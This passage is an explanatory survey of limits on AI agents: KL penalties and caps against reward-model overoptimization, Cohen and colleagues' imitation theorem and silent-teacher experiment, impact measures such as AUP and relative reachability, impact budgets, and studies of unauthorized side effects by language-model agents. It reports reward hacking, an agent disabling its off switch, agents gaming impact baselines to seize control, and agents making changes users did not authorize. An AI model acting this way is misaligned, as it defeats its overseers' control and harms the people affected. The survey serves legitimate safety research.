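Because the tail is heavy, $\log(1/p_t)$ eventually falls below any fixed multiple of $t$, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ rises. This holds however large the constant $c$ is, so a policy can earn any proxy reward at any positive KL.

For example, let $p_t = 1/t^3$ for levels above 1 and $c = 10$. Every policy in the table raises the average proxy reward by about 15.

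| Level $t$ | Reference probability | New probability | KL (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | One in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | One in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.020 | 1 billion |

If the true value $V$ is light-tailed, a policy very close to the reference in KL must have almost the same average $V$. The new policy therefore earns an enormous proxy reward but is no more useful than the model before training. Kwa and colleagues extend the proof to language models by choosing probabilities for whole answers and then working out the next-token probabilities that produce them.

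### Which caps escape

A hard cap on KL does not avoid this problem, because for any cap above zero, some row further down the table satisfies it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a cap, or a penalty tuned to a target KL, could do worse than a fixed penalty. Once a policy has used up the KL it is allowed, it can still raise its proxy reward by making its hacks more extreme, and it can free up KL for this by letting its ordinary answers get worse. They think reward and KL would more likely both keep growing under a fixed penalty, which at least leaves room for real improvement.

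A ratio cap does block this construction, which needs the ratio in the last column to grow without limit. With a cap of 148, the policy with the highest average proxy reward in this example draws only from the top 1/148 of the reference's outputs. Its average is 7.9, against 1.5 for the reference, so a gain of 15 is out of reach. The policy may still favor errors as much as the cap allows, but the average harm is at most 148 times the reference's.

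Capping the reward works too. If every output's reward lies in a range of width $B$, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy within $K$ nats of the reference can change the average reward by at most $B\sqrt{K/2}$. With a range of 10 and a KL cap of 0.02 nats, that is 1 point. *ARES* (2025) uses similar reasoning to control answer length, which it first clips to a maximum. The cap has to apply to each output. Kwa and colleagues show that squashing the *average* reward into a fixed range makes things worse, because the policy then gains most by driving its KL, and with it any real benefit, towards zero. They also argue that capping is the wrong remedy in share trading, where profits really are heavy-tailed and an agent with capped rewards would ignore the largest gains and losses.

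How much this should worry a developer today depends partly on whether training finds such policies, and the theorem shows only that they exist. In the second row of the table, training would have to sample about a billion answers from the reference model to get one that exceeds the level, although it might get there gradually through less extreme hacks.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested also looked light-tailed. The researchers scored 30,000 random token sequences with a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and with Starling 7B, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. Only Starling's scores on the random sequences were ambiguous. A search for sequences with unusually high rewards found nothing extreme either. A policy that produced the best sequence it found 1% of the time would drift 13.35 nats from the reference model and gain less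 than 0.03 points of reward.

Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty allows unlimited true value if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, but Gao still found overoptimization in experiments. This is probably because errors and true value are related, for example if the features that fool a reward model also make an answer worse. Two reward models are also a small sample, and rewards based on money or other real-world results could easily have heavier tails.

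### Imitating a trusted person

So far the reference model has been assumed to be trustworthy. In practice it is usually a model trained to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to such a model does not imply behaving like the people it was trained to predict.

Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, and an imitator that has learned from them gives it a probability of 0.5%. The imitator predicts the person very well by the usual measure, with a KL of only 0.005 nats from person to imitator. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL of zero from it, but the KL from the agent to the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what the person never would. KL does not obey the triangle inequality, so small KLs from the person to the imitator and from the agent to the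 imitator do not limit the KL from the agent to the person.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter programs. Any program that predicts the person well has an altered version, with an added instruction to maximize reward once some new kind of event happens. The two programs make identical predictions until that event, so no earlier data can separate them. If the instruction adds 20 bits, the altered program has at least $2^{-20}$ of the original's weight, about one in a million. An agent can then wait for the event and maximize reward for the rest of its life, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats.

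More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. Capping rewards does not help, since rewards in the theorem already have a maximum. A cap on total variation is worse than a cap on KL, because under it the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximize reward, even if the reference is the trusted person rather than an imitation.

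### The silent teacher

To test part of this argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference model. A small sentiment model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward.

The first attempt used a fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. The replacement was a network whose outputs cannot exceed a given KL budget over a whole conversation. This limit holds for the network's own outputs, which the projection in *TROLL* does not guarantee, so it is a hard cap.

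The teacher got worse even though it stayed within the cap. With a budget of 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and once both sides have gone quiet, Mixtral predicts more silence. The teacher therefore used most of its budget on the first few replies and could then stay silent while adding almost no KL. With 10 nats, it learned to stay silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's conversations better than the 20-nat teacher's in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat teacher's in 84.7%. Longer conversations did not weaken the effect, although they lowered the average KL per token. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor total KL rather than the per-token average.

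Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the experiment's four 10-nat runs because its agent had not learned to earn much reward, which makes the tighter cap look less protective than it was. Mixtral learned from text of all kinds rather than from a trusted teacher, so nobody can measure how far the agent strayed from one. They argue that real teachers go silent in fewer than one conversation in 22,000, which is plausible but a guess. Silence is also a simple strategy that happened to earn high reward, and they acknowledge that the experiment does not confirm the theorem's claim that strategies close to the maximum reward are simple in general.

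### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps every explanation of the person's behaviour that is still reasonably likely, and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of these explanations assigns. If one explanation gives an action 5% and another gives it zero, the imitator gives it zero. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person for help. *Consensus Sampling* uses a similar rule when its models disagree.

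At a suitable setting, the explanations the imitator keeps include the true one with high probability. When they do, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. The KL from any agent to the person is then no larger than the agent's KL to the imitator, so capping the KL to the imitator also caps the KL to the person. An agent under this cap therefore cannot take an action the person would never take.

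Nobody yet knows how to build this imitator at a practical scale. A group of models could approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend that where mistakes would be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same explanation. The agent would also sometimes have to stop and wait for a person's help, though Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that requests for help become rarer over time. Staying close to human behaviour may also rule out some of the most effective strategies.

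One reply to the theorem is that real language models are not ideal imitators and may dismiss strange explanations that a perfectly open-minded reasoner would keep. Cohen and colleagues answer that a failure in the ideal case should worry anyone whose models are getting closer to it. Another reply is to cap the ratio of the agent's probabilities to the imitator's instead of KL, since a KL cap of 14 nats would let an agent follow a takeover plan every time, even if the imitator gave the plan a probability of one in a million. But the ratio cap would have to cover the agent's whole lifetime, so it would allow very little change in any single choice.

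## Limits on an agent's effects on its surroundings

An agent can stay close to a trusted model and still do lasting damage with one unusual action. Some researchers therefore limit an agent's effects instead of its action probabilities. They use an impact measure, a number for how much the agent changes its surroundings compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. As with update size, a designer can subtract this number from the reward as a penalty or set a hard cap on it.

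### A penalty on changing the world

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine a very powerful AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips. Pursued without restraint, this goal favours seizing the whole planet's resources. They would give the AI the utility function

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ measures success at the goal, $R$ is the impact and $\mu$ sets how much impact counts.

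This approach requires $u$ to have an upper bound that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty. If $u$ counted paperclips, a large enough pile would outweigh any penalty. But if $u$ lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing has no impact, an AI that maximizes $U$, which is $u$ minus $\mu$ times the AI's impact, has an impact of at most $1/\mu$. A KL penalty caps drift in the same way when rewards are bounded.

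Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. They describe each possible future by billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their measures is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination $v$ of these facts:

$$R = \max_v \left| P(v \mid \text{on}) - P(v \mid \text{off}) \right|.$$

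They reject KL divergence for comparing the two worlds because the AI is certain to be on in one and cannot be on in the other, which makes the divergence infinite.

$R$ is large when an AI steers the world towards one particular state, but it can be tiny when an AI changes everything unpredictably. Suppose the future is equally likely to be any of a million combinations without the AI, and any of a different million with it. The total variation between the two distributions is 1, the maximum, but $R$ is only one in a million. An AI could therefore stay within a cap on $R$ without the cap protecting anyone.

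### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid having to list facts about the world. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), measures how an action changes the agent's own ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. For each auxiliary goal $i$, let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent could expect from that goal if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and pursued the goal from then on. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the penalty is

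$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

They divide this by $\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, the agent's total ability if it does nothing, and subtract $\lambda$ times the result from the reward. The idea is that breaking something valuable interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified.

Turner worked through a small example in a forum post, *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018). An agent stands near a bucket of paint and a closet with a one-way door. It has four auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if the agent can still achieve it: a painted floor, a clean floor, being in the closet, and being outside it.

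| Action | Painted | Clean | Inside | Outside | Penalty | Penalty after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Knock over the paint | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Enter the closet | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the default in *Conservative Agency*, the scaled penalty is 0.17 for knocking over the paint and 0.34 for entering the closet. If the designers want a painted floor and give it a reward of 1, the agent paints the floor and stays out of the closet. But if they mistakenly give a reward of 10 for entering the closet, the agent goes in. A hard limit of 0.3 on the scaled penalty would keep it out whatever the reward.

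Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, each of which tempts the agent into one side effect:

- pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it
- bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth
- disabling an off switch that would otherwise end the episode
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back
- blocking a pallet on its way to a person

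There were usually 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random value between 0 and 1. A version of attainable utility preservation (AUP) that learned by trial and error trained for 6,000 episodes in each of 50 trials. It avoided the side effect in every gridworld except the one with the off switch. It failed there because it compared only the immediate results of acting and doing nothing, so it missed most of the delayed effect. A version that planned nine steps ahead avoided the side effect in all five gridworlds. Even five random goals made the agent cautious, which supports the idea that damage interferes with most goals at once.

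Lowering $\lambda$ far enough in the crate test brought the side effects back. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never reached the goal in any of the gridworlds where reaching it ends the episode. Ending the episode reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the scaled penalty is exactly 1, and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal becomes $1 - \lambda$. If the reward had been 5, the threshold would have been 5, so the right weight depends on the scale of the reward, as it does for a KL penalty.

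Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned that a designer might lower the weight a million times while the AI does nothing, then skip the safe range with the next reduction. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) agree in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this tuning can jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour. The gridworlds did have a usable range of weights, but each had one known hazard, so the researchers could see when they had lowered the weight too far.

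In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) reports that attainable utility preservation (AUP) also worked in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, without making the agent worse at its task. He adds that he has no method that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

### How the baseline changes behaviour

Like PPO's clip, the baseline of an impact measure can favour some behaviours over others without anyone intending it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed this with a measure called relative reachability, which AUP generalizes. It is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state:

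$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\mathrm{Reach}(s'_t; s) - \mathrm{Reach}(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $s'_t$ the baseline state and $S$ the set of all states. Reach is 1 if the agent is already in state $s$, 0 if it can never get there, and usually smaller the longer it would take to get there.

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent has to walk to a goal square. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent receives a penalty for something the customer did. With relative reachability or the AUP measure, the agent took the sushi off the belt. It scored 0, on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. The penalized agent could reach its goal in the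 same number of steps either way, so its only reason to interfere was the penalty.

An inaction baseline compares the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent leaves the sushi alone because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But in another test, the agent earned its reward by saving a vase that was about to fall off a belt. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the intact vase counted as an impact at every later step. Under the standard form of relative reachability, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. It scored 0 again, compared with 0.98 for an agent with no penalty.

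Stepwise inaction, which AUP uses, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It removed both problems in these tests, but it works badly where doing nothing is dangerous. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

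| Baseline | What it compares the present with | What it can encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Stopping changes made by other people |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Undoing the good the agent has done |
| Stepwise inaction | The result of doing nothing now | Harm no worse than inaction would cause |

The measure can itself introduce a bias. An agent that avoids being switched off keeps more of its abilities, so penalizing only lost ability does not discourage it from disabling its off switch. When Turner and colleagues changed AUP to penalize only losses, the agent disabled the switch. AUP therefore penalizes gains in ability too. One objection, raised in a reply to *Towards a New Impact Measure*, is that this could cripple a useful agent. In the gridworld, the switch could represent a supervisor's command or an obstacle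 the agent ought to remove, and the penalty is the same in both cases.

These tests are good evidence that a poor baseline can make a safeguard worse than none, but weaker evidence that the better designs would work in practice. Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty weight for each test using a hidden score for safe behaviour, which a designer would not have. They also used a perfect simulator to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing.

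### From a penalty to a budget

A hard version of the same idea maximizes reward while keeping total impact within a budget $B$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t d_t\Big] \le B.$$

Here $r_t$ and $d_t$ are the reward and the impact at step $t$. This is a constrained Markov decision process, a type of problem that Altman covered in a 1999 book. Lindner and colleagues note that a penalty weight can act as the Lagrange multiplier for such a constraint. The limit applies to the average, so a budget of 1 unit would still allow a 1% chance of causing 100 units of impact.

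Krakovna and colleagues prefer penalties because hard constraints are inflexible. A rule that the agent must always be able to restore the starting state would prevent it from making an omelette, since breaking an egg is irreversible. This is an objection to a budget of zero. A budget of three broken objects allows a two-egg omelette, but it also lets the agent break a vase to finish a second sooner, because it loses no reward for impact within the budget. A penalty would stop the agent from breaking the vase for such a small gain, but would let it break a hundred vases for a large enough reward.

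Turner's 2018 proposal combines the two. He measures the penalty for a trivial action, such as making one paperclip, and calls this the impact unit. The agent then maximizes

$$u - \sum_t \frac{\text{Penalty}_t}{N \times \text{ImpactUnit}},$$

where $u$ lies between 0 and 1 and $N$ is the number of units in the budget. A plan that exceeds the budget scores below 0, and doing nothing never does, so the agent doesn't choose such a plan. Within the budget, every bit of impact still has a cost. In the paint example, Turner sets the impact unit at 0.5 and $N$ at 1, and averages over the four auxiliary goals. Knocking over the paint then uses half the budget and entering the closet uses all of it.

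The impact unit is hard to choose. If making a paperclip had unusually large effects, the whole budget would grow, so Turner suggests taking the smallest non-zero impact among 50 similar actions. The budget can also be too small. One respondent points out that if every other action makes people slightly more likely to switch the agent off, the agent may be unable to do anything useful. The same respondent notes that a constant penalty of 1.01 would meet all but one of Turner's requirements for an impact measure, although an agent with that penalty would never act. Turner would start with a small $N$ and raise it gradually, but he concedes that nobody can know before trying a larger budget which new plans it allows.

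### Ways around a budget

An agent can get around a limit on each action by splitting a large effect into many small ones, so Turner adds up the penalties over a whole plan. Even this fails if the agent forgets past penalties whenever it makes a new plan. Suppose pressing a button has a penalty of 0.1 and seems likely to earn 0.5. No single plan would include more than five presses, but an unlucky agent that keeps making new plans could press the button forever. Turner fixes this by carrying past penalties forward, although the total still resets after a long period, such as a century.

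A separate budget for each agent doesn't limit their combined effect. Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately use this loophole in a thought experiment about deflecting an asteroid with a laser. One AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one, and each acts as if the other were switched off. Neither expects to have much effect, because the laser would miss without the other coordinate, but together they save the Earth. Several agents could likewise each contribute a small part of a disaster while staying within budget, a risk that Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge.

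Designers must also decide whether undoing an effect should restore the budget that effect used. If the budget measures only the net difference from an inaction baseline, an agent can free up room by destroying the vase it has just saved. Turner's running total never goes down, which prevents this but also gives the agent no credit for useful repairs. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, where the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. With a stepwise baseline that looks ahead, opening the door counts the predicted breakage against the budget, and closing the door restores none of it.

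An agent could also manipulate the comparison between acting and doing nothing. One reply to Turner's post imagines an agent that can seize control in 100 steps. It first builds a device that will delay it by one step unless it does nothing at least once during that time. From then on, pausing uses up one step but avoids the one-step delay, so acting and pausing leave the agent equally able to pursue its goals. The measured impact of each further step towards seizing control is zero, and the whole scheme takes only one extra step. The agent would stay within its budget, but the measured impact would no longer reflect the agent's power.

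Even an accurate measure of impact may not reflect harm. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions yield the same amount of product, but one releases a tonne of toxic waste and the other releases ten tonnes of oxygen. Any penalty on mass favours the toxic reaction, and a cap of five tonnes rules out the harmless one. Adjusting the strength of the penalty or the cap can't fix this, because the measure ranks the two reactions in the wrong order.

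To fix the measure, someone has to say which effects are bad, and much of the appeal of measuring impact was that it avoided this task. A commenter in the 2019 forum discussion *Best Reasons for Pessimism About Impact of Impact Measures?* suggests that a useful measure may have to include some value judgements, but thinks this matters little as long as designing the measure is easier than teaching an AI everything people value. That standard seems reasonable, but it means that an impact budget is only as good as the value judgements used to define its unit.

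### Side effects of language-model agents

Recent work on language-model agents mostly evaluates effects by whether the user authorized them rather than by their size. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models of the GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 generation on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorized, and a program counted any other change the agent made as collateral damage. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email may not also comment on a linked internal ticket.

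Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, and about half of these runs affected people outside the workplace. Many of the errors came from 45 ambiguous requests, such as one to forward an email when two fit the description. The agents had instructions to ask for clarification in such cases, but they made a change without asking 38.8% of the time.

The study also reports collateral damage in 4.1% of successful runs on the 156 tasks that weren't ambiguous. Including the ambiguous tasks raises the rate to 12.8%, but this overstates the problem because those tasks had no goal to check and so always counted as successful. Success is still a poor guide to side effects. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 achieved their goals about equally often (88.1% and 87.6%), but made unauthorized changes in 7.5% and 23.9% of runs, respectively.

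Collateral damage occurred in about 9% of runs when the email or event stood alone, and in about 22% when it was part of a thread, a recurring series or a set of linked tickets. The same agent would therefore have more trouble staying within a fixed allowance for side effects in some workplaces than in others.

A list of authorized changes works like a budget of zero for every other change. It needs no inaction baseline, because it compares the agent's actions with the user's request. But someone has to decide what each request permits, and the list doesn't distinguish unauthorized changes by severity, so a stray comment on a ticket counts as much as a confidential email sent to a stranger.

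*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes limits that apply while an agent is working. One system, Progent, gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and another, POLAR, blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets providers label their tools as destructive, but these labels are only advisory. Blocking irreversible actions again raises the omelette problem, since an agent limited to reversible actions could not send an email.
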